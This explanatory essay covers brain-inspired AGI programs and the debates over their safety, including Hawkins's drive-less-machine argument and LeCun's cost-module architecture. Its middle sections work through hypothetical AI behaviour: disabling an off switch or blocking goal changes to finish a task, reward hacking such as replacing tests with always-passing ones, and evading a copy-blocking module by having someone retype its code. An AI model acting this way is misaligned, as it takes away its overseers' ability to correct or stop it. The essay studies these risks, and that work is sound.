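# How brain-inspired AI programs treat safety and alignment

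## What brain-inspired AI programs are and what safety means for them

Brain-inspired AI programs are companies, institutes and research groups that use principles of the brain as their main guide to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), software that can figure things out and get things done across roughly the same range as people. They are a small minority in a field that mostly builds large language models. Their goal is called brain-like AGI, a system that learns and reasons in ways similar to the human brain, whether its developers took the method from neuroscience or arrived at it independently. Several of these programs say their approach is safer than others, some because a machine need not have an animal's drives, some because people could inspect its reasoning, and some because a machine might come to feel and to care.

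### What gets copied

The word "brain-like" covers several kinds of project. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a survey of what neuroscience could do for safety, sorts them by Marr's levels, a standard scheme in neuroscience that distinguishes the task the brain is solving, the procedure it uses, and how neurons carry out that procedure. Brain-inspired AI programs mostly aim to reproduce the task and the procedure on ordinary computers. In *The Thousand Brains Project*, Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins (2024) see no need to simulate the electrical spikes of neurons, and they will use an engineering solution where it works better than the biological one. A program can count as brain-inspired even if its system has rather low biological plausibility, meaning that the system's parts and learning rules don't closely resemble those of real nervous systems.

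Some researchers aim to simulate the brain itself rather than copy only its learning procedure. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), scientists at Stanford plan to train a model of the human brain on data they will collect over five years, though questions remain about whether the model is useful or feasible. Emulating a particular person's brain would go further. If it worked, the emulation would have that person's wants and temper as well as their intelligence. Someone who copies only a learning procedure doesn't copy any wants and has to decide what to put in their place, and much of the safety argument depends on that.

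Mapping Ignorance's *Neuromorphic computing rethinks how computing should work* (2026) describes an effort to redesign the computer itself, using brain-like chips. In principle, both brain-like and conventional algorithms could run on either kind of chip, so we can infer little from the hardware about what a machine will try to do.

### The main programs

Numenta is the oldest of these programs. Jeff Hawkins, known for his work on handheld computers, co-founded it in 2005 to reverse-engineer the neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain, according to the Computer History Museum's *Jeff Hawkins*. In January 2025, Numenta moved its most ambitious work into an independent nonprofit, the Thousand Brains Project, led by the neuroscientist Viviane Clay, with Hawkins as adviser and board member. The project's software, Monty, learns objects by moving sensors across them, much as a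 person can recognize a coffee cup by running one finger over it. The work is at an early stage, and the Thousand Brains Project's *2026/04* (2026) lists 197 accepted code changes and a couple of research prototypes for the first quarter of 2026.

Dileep George, another Numenta co-founder, went on to co-found Vicarious in 2010, with Scott Phoenix as chief executive. It raised $250 million from investors including Jeff Bezos, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, according to ChannelE2E's *Alphabet-Owned Intrinsic Acquires Robots-as-a-Service Company Vicarious*. Vicarious became known for a vision system that could break text CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters websites use to keep bots out, and it also supplied robots to industry. Alphabet's robotics company Intrinsic then bought the business, while George and a smaller team went to DeepMind.

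George has since moved again, to the Astera Institute. The institute was founded in 2020 and says its AGI research program, Obelisk, began the same year. In *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, Astera co-founder Jed McCaleb (2026) announced in February that George would lead AGI research alongside the neuroscientist Doris Tsao as chief scientist. McCaleb said Astera was committing over $1 billion over the next decade and described the aim as "safe, efficient and aligned AGI".

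DeepMind, which started in London in 2010 under Demis Hassabis, was a brain-inspired program in its early years. According to an essay in Asterisk, he gave talks with titles like "A systems neuroscience approach to building AGI", and the company's 2013 Atari-playing system drew on two findings about the brain. The hippocampus rehearses past experience, and some dopamine neurons respond to the gap between the reward an animal expected and the reward it got. By around 2020, many in the field had concluded that simple methods with enormous amounts of data and computing power worked better than hand-crafted ones, brain-inspired or not.

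The computer scientist Yann LeCun has proposed a path to AGI that does not rely on large language models. According to the Asterisk essay, his proposal overlaps substantially with the picture of the brain that many of these programs share. A few ventures start from active inference, a theory in which an agent perceives and acts so as to reduce the mismatch between its model and its observations. For example, someone who lifts a cup she thought was full and finds it light can reduce the mismatch by changing her belief about the cup or by filling it. Other researchers want to build machines that have an inner state to maintain. They start from homeostasis, which means keeping internal quantities such as temperature or energy close to target values (setpoints), as a thermostat does for a room.

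### The vocabulary of safety

Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behavior match what its designers, or people generally, want. A taxi driver who hears "the airport, as fast as you can" does not drive on the sidewalk, because he understands what the passenger meant and does not want to hurt anyone. An aligned machine would need that understanding and also something that served the same function as the driver's desire not to hurt people.

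A reward function is the rule that scores what happens to a learning system and so shapes what it comes to want. If parents pay a child a dollar for every book she finishes, that rule is a reward function, and it may lead her to prefer very short books. The nearest thing in an animal is a drive, a built-in want such as hunger or fear. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety, distinguishes drives from explicit goals. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, Byrnes (2026) gives the example of wanting to get out of debt, a goal nobody is born with, which comes from drives combined with a great deal of learning. Safety researchers also worry about goals in general, because so many of them call for the same means. A machine will usually do better at designing solar cells or enlarging a bank balance if it stays switched on and gains resources. This tendency is called instrumental convergence.

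A world model is a learned internal model of how things are and how they change, which a system can use to predict and plan. People use one when they cross their own bedroom in the dark. A world model is separate from the goals that a system uses it to pursue.

Interpretability is the degree to which people can work out from a system's internals why it does what it does. Similarly, an itemized receipt lets a customer find out why her grocery bill is so high, which she couldn't do if the shopkeeper had simply named a total from experience. Some brain-inspired programs claim explainability by design, meaning that people can read an architecture's reasoning without any later analysis.

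Mineault and colleagues group technical safety work under robustness (coping with unexpected inputs), specification (getting the machine to aim at what people meant) and assurance (being able to verify that it does). Leaving drives out and building care in are both proposals about specification. The promise of a readable machine concerns assurance, which cannot replace specification, because an engineer might inspect a system perfectly and learn only that it has the wrong goal. Likeness to people also does little to establish that a system is safe. Mineault and colleagues point out that humans wage war, favor their own kind and fall for manipulation, and they advise copying selected properties of the brain instead of the whole.

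### A learner and something to steer it

Many of these programs treat the neocortex as a general-purpose learner with much the same structure throughout, and older structures beneath it as the source of drives. Hawkins relies on this division when he claims that a machine without drives would be safe. Byrnes has developed a detailed version of the same view but reaches the opposite conclusion about risk.

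In his account, more than 90% of the human brain belongs to a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, hippocampus, amygdala and cerebellum. This subsystem learns from scratch, so its outputs are useless early in life and improve only as experience adjusts an enormous number of internal settings. The rest of the brain is the steering subsystem, basically the hypothalamus and brainstem, which follows species-specific rules set by the genome. For instance, cold causes goosebumps, and a shortage of food causes hunger and makes it rewarding when the cortex succeeds in finding food.

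Those reward signals explain how similar learning machinery can produce such different animals. A squirrel's brainstem might reward burying nuts in the fall, while a human's rewards high social status. Byrnes admits this is oversimplified, but the principle is familiar from machine learning, where one algorithm can get very good at chess or Go depending on the reward and data it receives.

One of his better arguments concerns eyesight. Mammals process what they see twice, once in the visual cortex and once in the superior colliculus, a largely innate visual center in the brainstem. A mouse runs from an expanding dark shape overhead because the shape is often a bird. The visual cortex learns from scratch, so it is impossible to predict which of its neurons, if any, will come to represent such shapes. The genome therefore cannot wire the reaction to the visual cortex, and the reflex needs its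 own detector outside it.

Anything more abstract than a dark shape raises the same difficulty. A scientist who makes a mistake in front of a colleague she admires will feel shame, but no innate circuit could contain the concept of an admired colleague. Byrnes proposes that certain circuits in the learning subsystem, which he calls "Thought Assessors", learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do, and in doing so connect learned ideas to innate reactions.

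The Asterisk essay is sympathetic to the theory but calls it far from validated in its details. It cites a 2023 *Nature* study by Fei Chen and colleagues that found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's distinct cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. One would expect this if evolution had stored its species-specific rules there, but a count of cell types cannot show what the cells compute. Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker and Leda Cosmides argue that the cortex also has built-in specialized machinery. If they are right, know-how and wants may be harder to separate than the theory suggests.

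### The trouble with "old brain, new brain"

Hawkins and George describe this in terms of an old brain and a new one, a framing to which neuroscientists strongly object. The language goes back to the triune brain theory, which Paul MacLean and Carl Sagan popularized in the 1960s and 1970s. MacLean divided the forebrain into formations inherited from reptiles, early mammals and recent mammals. He compared them to "three interconnected biological computers", each with its own intelligence and memory, in a passage that *The Brain Is Adaptive Not Triune* quotes and rejects.

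Cesario, Johnson and Eisthen (2020), in *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside*, criticize the belief that evolution added newer brain structures on top of older ones, and that the newer structures brought flexible behavior and language. They write that neurobiologists abandoned this belief long ago, but introductory psychology textbooks kept teaching it. Byrnes, drawing on Cisek's *Resynthesizing behavior through phylogenetic refinement* (2019), notes that the earliest vertebrates already had precursors of all three layers half a billion years ago, including the tissue that later gave rise to the neocortex. The deep parts of the brain also kept evolving. *Comparative analysis of four nuclei in the human brainstem* reports clusters of cells in the human brainstem that have not been found in other species.

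Byrnes accepts all of this and calls the triune theory rubbish. In his version, both subsystems are ancient and both have grown more elaborate. Even fruit flies send smell signals along two routes, one of them to a learning center. He separates the subsystems by whether their content comes from experience or from the genome, so he also groups brain regions differently. MacLean counted the basal ganglia as reptilian and put the hypothalamus in the middle layer, whereas Byrnes assigns most of the basal ganglia to the learning subsystem and the hypothalamus to the steering subsystem. He does keep one part of the triune theory, that flexible intelligence takes a very large learning subsystem. The telencephalon, a region that mostly overlaps with the learning subsystem, makes up 87% of brain volume in humans, 79% in chimpanzees, 51% in chickens and 22% in frogs.

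Showing that nobody has a lizard brain corrects Hawkins's evolutionary history but barely affects his safety argument. That argument depends on being able to separate a learner from the source of its wants, however old either part is. Byrnes relies on the same separation when he warns that whoever builds the learner will have to supply its wants, and that no one yet knows which wants would be safe.

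### Judging a program's attitude to risk

Public statements are the easiest evidence to find and the easiest to produce. In his announcement, McCaleb concedes that nobody knows how to keep a system's goals in line with human values when circumstances change, which is more than many founders would put in writing. But the announcement is also meant to recruit people, and it shows what he wants them to associate with Astera rather than how anyone there spends the working day. Leaving safety out of a statement can be just as misleading. Clay and colleagues list a universal platform, a new way of thinking about machine intelligence and some persuasive demonstrations as their long-term goals, and they don't mention preventing harm. Yet Hawkins, one of the three authors, had already devoted a large section of his 2021 book *A Thousand Brains* to catastrophic risk.

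Staff lists are harder to embellish, but they are also hard to interpret for small teams. The Thousand Brains Project became independent with seven full-time employees, so its lack of a safety department means much less than it would at a company with thousands of people. Even when a team employs a safety researcher, that person may have no say over what the engineers build.

It is also hard to tell how much money goes to safety. McCaleb's billion dollars covers the whole AGI effort, and he does not say in his announcement what share will go to alignment. Even an itemized budget would be open to dispute, because a better world model could make a machine both easier to check and more powerful. Mineault and colleagues prefer proposals that help safety without drastically increasing capability, a sensible rule that is probably hard to apply.

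The same publication policy can count for or against a program. The Thousand Brains Project released its code in November 2024 under a license that permits commercial use, and Numenta has pledged not to assert its related patents. Outsiders can therefore test the project's claims about its system, which is valuable, but they can also build on the code for their own purposes, and nobody can recall it. A program that publishes nothing may be doing so out of caution or to protect a product.

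The remaining evidence is contact with critics. Byrnes has written replies to both Hawkins and George, and he credits Hawkins with treating the consequences of AGI as his own problem when most researchers leave them to others. But these replies show only that Byrnes was paying attention to the builders. An answer from the builders, or a design they changed because of his criticism, would be better evidence.

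## The claim that a machine without drives is safe

Hawkins makes his case in "The Existential Risks of Machine Intelligence", a chapter of *A Thousand Brains*. He thinks people who expect intelligent machines to turn on humanity misunderstand what intelligence is, so he starts by defining it.

### Intelligence as a map

Hawkins defines intelligence as the ability to learn a model of the world, and he equates a more sophisticated model with greater intelligence. On Lex Fridman's podcast, he gave the example of a water bottle he had never picked up before. He knew that the cap would make a sound, turn and come off because he had learned how bottles behave.

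Hawkins then compares the model to a map. A map could lead a doctor or a gang of raiders to a village, but it doesn't want anyone to go there. He argues that the neocortex likewise can work out how to reach a goal but has no goals of its own. An engineer who copies only the neocortex therefore leaves out the source of an animal's drives. Hawkins concludes that machines will be ambitious or keen to survive only if their designers make a special effort to give them these drives.

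Hawkins uses this claim to answer the worry that a machine might pursue a harmful goal and refuse to stop, like the enchanted broom in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" that keeps fetching water. He says this would require two improbable things. First, the machine would have to accept one request and then ignore all later ones, and he asks why anyone would design such a machine. Second, it would have to get enough resources to defeat every human effort to stop it, which he thinks would mean controlling most of the world's communications, production and transportation. He admits that a machine in charge of nuclear weapons could resort to blackmail, but says people already guard against the same danger from humans by requiring more than one person to launch a missile.

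People who worry about AI accept much of this claim. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did a lot to spread that worry, holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. He calls this the orthogonality thesis, according to Quanta Magazine. Hawkins is dismissive of Bostrom, but they agree that intelligence alone doesn't give a machine any particular goal.

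Hawkins also expects his machines to have goals. He imagines robots building a settlement on Mars and points out that nobody would want them to sit idle. The machine he is defending therefore has a task but no hunger, fear or ambition. The disagreement is about what such a machine would do.

### The argument from evolution

Two years before Hawkins's book, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and LeCun reached a similar conclusion from evolution. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a September 2019 essay for Scientific American, they argue that intelligence no more creates an urge to dominate than horns do. They think people confuse intelligence with that urge because the two went together in our own history, when clever primates could use their wits to gain status and leave more offspring. Natural selection also gave animals a survival instinct. AI systems never went through natural selection, they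 argue, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

Zador and LeCun draw their evidence from other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants cooperate closely without clear dominance hierarchies, while the males often fight because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans mostly live alone, and the females don't seek dominance. Zador and LeCun suggest that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. This is decent evidence that an intelligent creature needn't enjoy power, but it doesn't show whether a creature with no taste for power might seek it for some other reason. Critics raised this point when LeCun shared the essay on Facebook.

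### The coffee robot

*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records the exchange. One commenter described an AI whose goal was to make as much money as possible on the stock market, and which would resist being shut down because that would interfere with its goal. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who had warned about this for years, then gave a simpler example of a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off on the way, and the robot has a button that would switch off the person. Russell wrote that the robot would press the button without any hatred, desire for power or survival instinct, and he called this "a simple mathematical observation".

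In a milder version, the robot can only disable its own off switch. Suppose that delivering the coffee is worth 1 and nothing else counts. There is a 20% chance that someone will switch the robot off before the coffee arrives, and the time and effort of disabling the switch subtract 0.05 from that value.

- Leaving the switch alone is worth 0.80 × 1 + 0.20 × 0 = 0.80.
- Disabling the switch is worth 1 − 0.05 = 0.95.

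The robot disables its off switch. The calculation doesn't include a fear of death, and being off scores zero only because a robot that is off doesn't deliver coffee. The robot would do the same if its job were making tea or designing solar cells, which is the simplest form of instrumental convergence.

A robot does better to disable its off switch whenever the value it loses by doing so is less than the chance of a shutdown multiplied by the value of the task. Russell's claim that any chance of a shutdown, however small, would be enough is true only if the robot loses nothing by disabling the switch. If the task is worth 1, disabling the switch loses 0.05, and the chance of a shutdown is 3%, the robot can expect 0.97 if it leaves the switch alone and 0.95 if it disables it. Small risks add up over a long job, though. A robot with a hundred cups to deliver, and a 3% risk before each one that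 someone will switch it off for good, can expect to deliver only about 31, so it would do better to lose 0.05 once and deliver them all.

LeCun's first reply was that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. That's right for a single delivery, but it is less comforting for the work people would most want such machines to do, such as running a factory, where there is always another task to finish.

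### What the arithmetic takes for granted

The result depends on several assumptions, and Byrnes listed the main ones when he discussed Russell's argument on Numenta's forum. One is that the robot's goal concerns how the future turns out. A robot that wanted to do whatever its overseer wanted would plausibly leave the switch alone. The robot must also have foresight, because one that chose each step for its immediate benefit would never consider the switch. And it must understand its own situation. A chess program looks many moves ahead, but it models only the board, not the computer it runs on or the plug that powers it.

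Each assumption suggests a way to make machines safer. Byrnes said that researchers were working on all of them but did not know how to build a system that would reliably have the right property. Some of these approaches would also make the machine less useful, since a robot with no foresight can't build anything on Mars.

The argument is awkward for Hawkins because most of its premises follow from his own definition of intelligence. A machine that uses a rich model of the world to imagine the consequences of its actions will be able to predict what happens when someone presses an off switch. The model is harmless without a goal, but once the machine has one, a better model helps it find better ways to evade the people in charge. The two things Hawkins considers improbable also aren't independent, since a machine that plans well enough to see why it should evade an order is more likely to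 be good at acquiring resources.

The second improbability still has some force. Zador objected that killing people is the robot's best plan only because Russell set up the example that way. In the real world, people would retaliate or build protector robots, so the penalty for attacking them might be far above 0.05. An all-powerful robot would also have gentler options, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell answered that a robot nobody can ever switch off is one of the things he wants to avoid. I think both had a point if we separate the two dangers, since a robot may need very little power to resist one person but needs a great deal to threaten everyone.

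LeCun mainly answered that nobody competent would build such a machine without safeguards in its objective. A penalty of 0.20 for disabling the switch would be enough here, since it lowers the value of doing so to 0.75. But the penalty would have to cover any other action with the same effect. Byrnes gives the example of a robot that sees someone coming with a new order and shuts off its audio input. The penalty would also have to grow with the size of the job, because 0.20 is negligible when a hundred cups are at stake.

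LeCun also said that designers would include a way to add new terms to the objective later. But judged by the robot's current objective, a change of objective is much like a shutdown. If there is a 20% chance that someone will reassign the robot to fetching tea, the expected value of the coffee task is again 0.80 if the robot allows the change and 0.95 if it prevents the change, after a deduction of 0.05 for doing so.

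Russell and LeCun drew opposite lessons from Facebook, LeCun's employer, which had stopped maximizing clicks after seeing the effects. Russell took this as proof that capable people do give powerful systems the wrong objective. LeCun saw an ordinary case of noticing a problem and fixing it. The example undermines the idea that only a fool would choose a bad objective, but it is weak evidence that people could always fix one, because Facebook's software could not foresee and prevent the correction.

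Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, tried to summarize the dispute by suggesting that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk. By the end, LeCun agreed that nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives and that objectives must be open to revision. He still doubted that anyone would accidentally build a powerful machine whose objective people couldn't change.

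He also pointed out that essentially no AI system was autonomous. That was fair in 2019, but companies now sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks. In tests, some current models have resisted being stopped, although it is unclear how much of this comes from planning and how much from imitating human writing.

### A robot that isn't sure what people want

Russell proposes that we stop giving machines fixed objectives. A machine would instead aim to serve people's preferences while remaining uncertain about what they are. He, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and other colleagues studied this idea in a model called the off-switch game. If a person reaches for the switch, the robot can treat that as evidence that it is about to do something she wouldn't like.

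A small change to the coffee example shows why this helps. Suppose the robot estimates a 60% chance that the coffee would be worth 1 to its owner and a 40% chance that it would be worth −1, perhaps because her doctor has told her to avoid caffeine. She knows which is true, but 20% of the time she mistakenly stops the robot when she should let it go ahead, or lets it go ahead when she should stop it.

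- Disabling the switch is worth 0.60 − 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.15.
- Leaving the switch alone is worth 0.60 × 0.80 − 0.40 × 0.20 = 0.40.

This robot leaves the switch alone because it benefits from its owner's knowledge, even though it can plan ahead and knows what the switch does. That benefit shrinks as the robot becomes surer of what she wants. The two options are equally good when it is 85% sure that she wants the coffee, and when it is completely sure, their values return to 0.80 and 0.95. Uncertainty therefore protects people only while the robot has more to gain from their judgment than to lose from their mistakes. A robot that is confident and wrong is the most likely to resist being stopped, even though people need to stop it most.

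### Hawkins's replies

Hawkins knew of Russell's argument before his own book came out. At a Numenta research meeting in 2020, he discussed Russell's book *Human Compatible* and said he found it hard to believe that a machine would keep pursuing an old objective after receiving a new one. He said that he might pursue something aggressively himself, but that he would say OK if someone asked him to stop.

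Byrnes answered on Numenta's forum. He conceded that it would be too strong to say that a machine with an objective will always resist being stopped. But he thought Hawkins was considering the wrong moment. The robot will follow a new objective once programmers have given it one, but the danger is that it will see the change coming and try to prevent it. Byrnes compared the robot to a writer halfway through the Great American Novel, who doesn't want to die before finishing it and would be just as unwilling to have brain surgery that removed the desire to write.

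*A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a philosophy paper, argues that rationality doesn't require agents to protect their goals, because an agent that abandons a goal doesn't thereby fail to take a required means to any goal it has. A novelist who no longer wants to write, for example, isn't neglecting anything she wants. The argument may well be right, but it is less reassuring about a machine that ranks its plans by its current goal, since a plan that ends with someone replacing that goal will get a low score. Designers would need to build a machine that ranks plans differently.

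One of Hawkins's colleagues at the meeting said that a machine that obeyed any random person would be very dangerous, so "follow later orders" can't be the whole rule. Another suggested that the machine should propose its actions and wait for approval. Byrnes supported this but didn't know how to ensure that the proposals would be honest and complete.

A forum member argued that a truly intelligent machine would have many goals at once, because it would understand too much about the world to fixate on fetching coffee. Byrnes replied that a person with one consuming goal also learns about many things that help achieve it. His example was someone determined to understand the brain and build intelligent machines, who might end up studying venture capital, management and nutrition. He also thought Russell's argument required only some long-term planning toward strongly held goals, which people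 manage at least some of the time.

Another member made a better defense of Hawkins in the forum thread *My "Thousand Brains" book review*. They argued that the robot wanted to please its owner rather than to get coffee, so switching from coffee to tea would not change its goal. Byrnes agreed that doing whatever the owner wants is a good goal without the obvious problems, but said the hard part is getting a machine to have it. Hawkins's obedient machine would then be possible, but it would be safe almost entirely because someone had given it the right goal, rather than because it lacked drives.

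In July 2021, Hawkins debated the subject with the writer Sam Harris in *The Future of Intelligence*, an episode of Harris's podcast. According to *Nothing to worry about in AGI*, a blogger's account of the conversation, Harris argued that machines would think so much faster than people that even their makers wouldn't understand what was going on inside them. He also said there must be countless ways to stumble into danger. Hawkins accepted that there was risk but denied that it was existential. He said worried people were confusing intelligent machines with humans and the way humans have treated animals and one another. He said engineers could put bad things in computers, just as they could make bad cars, but "we don't do that."

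Cars are a strange example because LeCun had used them in 2019 to make nearly the opposite point, that every new technology brings mistakes and that early cars didn't have seat belts. Carmakers were able to learn from crashes because no single crash was a catastrophe for everyone. Harris was worried about a mistake that would leave nobody able to learn from it.

Hawkins hasn't changed his mind since founding the Thousand Brains Project. In *Jeff Hawkins and Viviane Clay on the Thousand Brains Theory*, an episode of The Jim Rutt Show, he again compared the neocortex to a map and saw very little risk in the technology itself. He added that someone will have to embed the model in a larger system and give it goals, and that this part calls for care. So he recognizes the hazard but attributes it to whoever applies the technology.

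### A machine that only predicts

The map argument is most convincing for a machine that has no goals and only makes predictions. In the thread about Byrnes's review, one forum member imagined a slice of artificial cortex in a dish. Someone asks it whether it will rain next month, and it answers yes and does nothing else. Safety researchers call this kind of system tool AI. It has no goal that being switched off would prevent it from achieving.

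A machine without drives could still cause trouble if people act on its predictions. If a widely trusted machine forecasts a run on a bank, depositors may rush to withdraw their money and make the forecast come true. Training that favors accurate forecasts could then favor forecasts that influence events, although nobody intended that. Keeping the machine's own influence out of its training data would reduce this problem. A reader of Byrnes's review raised a different possibility, that training might produce a process inside the predictor with its own goals, even if nobody designed it.

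It is also unclear whether a brain-like system could be a pure predictor. Another forum member found it hard to see how a machine could choose between actions, including between answers, with nothing to drive the choice. This matters especially for the Thousand Brains approach, in which the system learns by moving its sensors. Byrnes points out that an intelligence wandering in a forest could keep improving its models of insects, dirt or clouds, so something has to direct it to what people care about. A fairly innocent rule might do this, such as sending the sensor wherever the model is least certain, but the system would still be deciding where to look next, which a map doesn't have to do.

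Byrnes was enthusiastic about tool AI for a month or two. He then came to believe its safety guarantees were weaker than he had thought, and began to doubt that it would be capable enough. In his picture of the cortex, ideas gain influence by making correct predictions and by leading to reward. Without reward, the system can't choose among ideas that make themselves true. The prediction "I will move my arm" is correct whenever the arm moves, so its accuracy doesn't show whether moving the arm was wise.

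The same applies to habits of thought. A person facing a hard problem may break it into parts, brainstorm and give up on dead ends, and she learns from success which of these habits are worth keeping. Byrnes thinks that a system without rewards could answer questions when the answer immediately "jumps to mind", as he said GPT-3 did, but would struggle to learn these habits. The way language models are developed partly supports him, since developers first train them to predict text and then use rewards to make them better at working through hard problems. But a model trained only to predict text can pick up some good habits by imitating the people who wrote it, so it may get further without rewards than his argument suggests.

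Byrnes doesn't want to discourage others from trying to build a capable machine without rewards. But he expects people won't be satisfied with one, because they want robots and a world in which machines do the work. He doubts they could agree to build only tools without conclusive proof that machines with goals would cause a catastrophe.

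## What happens when goals are added: reward functions and guardrails

Hawkins briefly describes how an intelligent machine could get its goals. In *A Thousand Brains* he imagines a conversation between the older parts of the brain and the neocortex. The older parts report hunger. The neocortex answers that it knows two places that had food in the past, one along a river and the other across a field where tigers live. It has no preference between them. The older parts associate tigers with danger, so they release chemicals that make the neocortex drop the plan to cross the field.

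In his review of the book, Byrnes drew this as a diagram with two boxes. One is the neocortex, which proposes plans, and the other is labeled "Judge" and scores them as good or bad. He thinks someone could build a goal-seeking machine this way. But Hawkins doesn't say what program should go in the Judge box, and Byrnes considers that the hard part.

### What the Judge has to do

Byrnes works through Hawkins's example of robots that build a settlement on Mars. The Judge can't be an intelligent machine that understands Mars, because it would then need goals of its own, which someone would have to install. So Byrnes assumes it is a fairly simple program written by people. Such a program has no concept of a settlement, an oxygen machine, or a lubricant. It receives only patterns of activity from the artificial neocortex and has no way to interpret them.

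Suppose the robots need oxygen. That takes a machine, the machine needs a gear, the gear needs a lubricant, and there isn't any. The neocortex has to brainstorm, and the Judge has to favor ideas that might lead to a lubricant over ideas that lead nowhere. Byrnes's answer is that approval can spread backward from the goal:

1. The Judge starts with a high score for the pattern that represents a finished settlement. Byrnes admits he doesn't know how anyone would arrange this.
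2. The neocortex comes up with a plan in which an oxygen machine makes the settlement possible, and the Judge stores a good score for the "oxygen machine" pattern.
3. A later plan uses a gear to complete the oxygen machine, so the gear's pattern gets a good score too, and eventually so does the lubricant's.

The robots can then look for a lubricant without thinking about the settlement. Byrnes believes the human brain has a mechanism like this. For example, someone saving for a house may start to feel pleased whenever she finds a cheap lunch.

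One reader of the review suggested that the Judge could be a neural network, complex enough to recognize good and bad plans but with no motivations of its own. Byrnes agreed, but asked how anyone would train it. He doubted that 5,000 examples of a machine accepting correction and 5,000 of a machine resisting it would be enough. A network would make the Judge better at distinguishing between plans, but people would still have to decide which ones it should approve.

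### Two ways for the scores to go wrong

Safety researchers call it outer misalignment when the Judge itself rewards the wrong thing. Byrnes imagines a machine that runs a company. The shareholders' lawyers insist that its Judge score it only on the share price. For a year or two, the machine makes good business decisions. Then it becomes capable enough to work out that hacking the stock exchange would raise the price much more than better products, and that it should stop anyone from repairing the exchange afterward.

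On a small scale, programs have already found ways to earn points without doing the intended task. Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, mentions a program that learned to play the boat-racing game Coast Runners and racked up points by spinning in circles while on fire instead of following the course. Similarly, a program that earns points when its code passes a set of tests may replace the tests with ones that always pass.

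Inner misalignment occurs when the learned scores drift away from the scores the Judge would give the actual results. A planner has to rely on learned scores because a plan's results don't exist yet. Byrnes's clearest example is a person who refuses to try an addictive drug. The brain's innate reward function would score the drug very highly, but her learned values score it badly, so she never takes it. Some people with an alcohol problem take disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, which amounts to editing their own reward function. This behavior is admirable in a person, but in a machine it would mean overruling and then rewriting the reward function its engineer wrote.

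Byrnes also uses Hawkins as an example. *A Thousand Brains* has a section on how the neocortex can thwart the old brain, and Hawkins favors this. Byrnes finds it remarkable that Hawkins plans to defeat his own Judge but can't see what might go wrong when engineers put one into a machine.

Most errors of this kind correct themselves. If a robot overrates a type of gear, it will use the gear, get a poor result and lower the score. But this correction comes too late for actions that nobody can undo, such as a machine copying itself to someone else's computers or changing its own reward function.

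### A car's automatic brakes

Hawkins expects engineers to add safety features as well as goals. His car normally responds to the pedals, but if it detects an obstacle he is about to hit, it overrides him and brakes. He thinks intelligent machines will have similar built-in behaviors. LeCun credits automatic braking systems, which are mandatory in Europe, with a 40% reduction in frontal collisions (LeCun and Manyika, 2026, *Learning Abstractions*).

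A car's safety features work partly because no other part of the car is trying to get around them. Byrnes considers a safety module meant to stop a robot from copying itself by detecting and blocking any attempt to copy its source code. If copying itself would help the robot reach its goal, the module is one more obstacle, and the robot is much better at solving problems than the module is. It might, for example, pay somebody to retype the code.

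Byrnes would install the module anyway, because it could prevent accidents while the machine is still learning and clumsy. For a highly capable machine, he sees two options. The engineers could give it goals that make it value the module and even repair it if it broke, but they would still have to solve the problem of installing goals. Or they could build a barrier that no machine could get through. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter and colleagues have sketched one with airtight boxes, Faraday cages and laser interlocks. Byrnes likens it to something from a heist movie but thinks it might work. Such a barrier wouldn't suit Hawkins's construction robots, which have to work in the open.

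### How LeCun's machine would choose an action

LeCun has gone into much more detail than Hawkins about how goals would fit into a machine. *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) proposes an architecture in which an actor proposes actions, a world model predicts their results, and a cost module scores those results. The scores measure discomfort, so the machine looks for actions whose predicted results score low. The cost module has two parts. The intrinsic cost is hard-wired and scores how bad the current situation is, and the critic learns to predict future intrinsic cost. In Byrnes's terms, the intrinsic cost is the Judge's program and the critic holds the learned scores.

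For a situation *s*, the total cost is

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s),

where IC is the intrinsic cost and TC (for "trainable cost") is the critic's estimate. The intrinsic cost is itself a weighted sum,

IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + … + uₖICₖ(s),

in which each term is a built-in drive, such as avoiding a low battery, and each *u* sets how much that drive counts. The machine chooses an action as follows:

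1. It estimates the current situation from its sensors.
2. The actor proposes a sequence of actions.
3. The world model predicts the situations that would follow.
4. The cost module scores each predicted situation and adds up the scores.
5. The actor adjusts the sequence to lower the total, and the machine repeats the prediction and scoring until it has found a cheap plan.
6. It carries out the first action or two, then looks again and makes a new plan.
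7. It stores the situations and their costs, which later help to train the critic.

LeCun presented a version of this design in a lecture at Brown University in April 2026. The slides, *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), show a task cost at the end of the plan and guardrail costs along the way. A guardrail is a term that raises the cost of a plan if it leads to an unsafe situation. For example, if a kitchen robot has to carry a knife to the sink while a child is in the way, a guardrail could raise the cost of moving the knife close to the child.

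- Walking straight past the child has a task cost of 2 and a guardrail cost of 10, for a total of 12.
- Waiting until the child has left has a task cost of 5, because it takes longer, and a guardrail cost of 0, for a total of 5.

The robot rejects the dangerous plan before it moves, and waits instead. It doesn't need to have hurt anyone to learn this. LeCun also applies guardrails to long plans. In his example of a trip from his New York office to Paris, one level of the system plans to reach the airport, a lower level plans to get down to the street and find a taxi, and each level has its own guardrails.

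### What LeCun and AMI Labs say about safety

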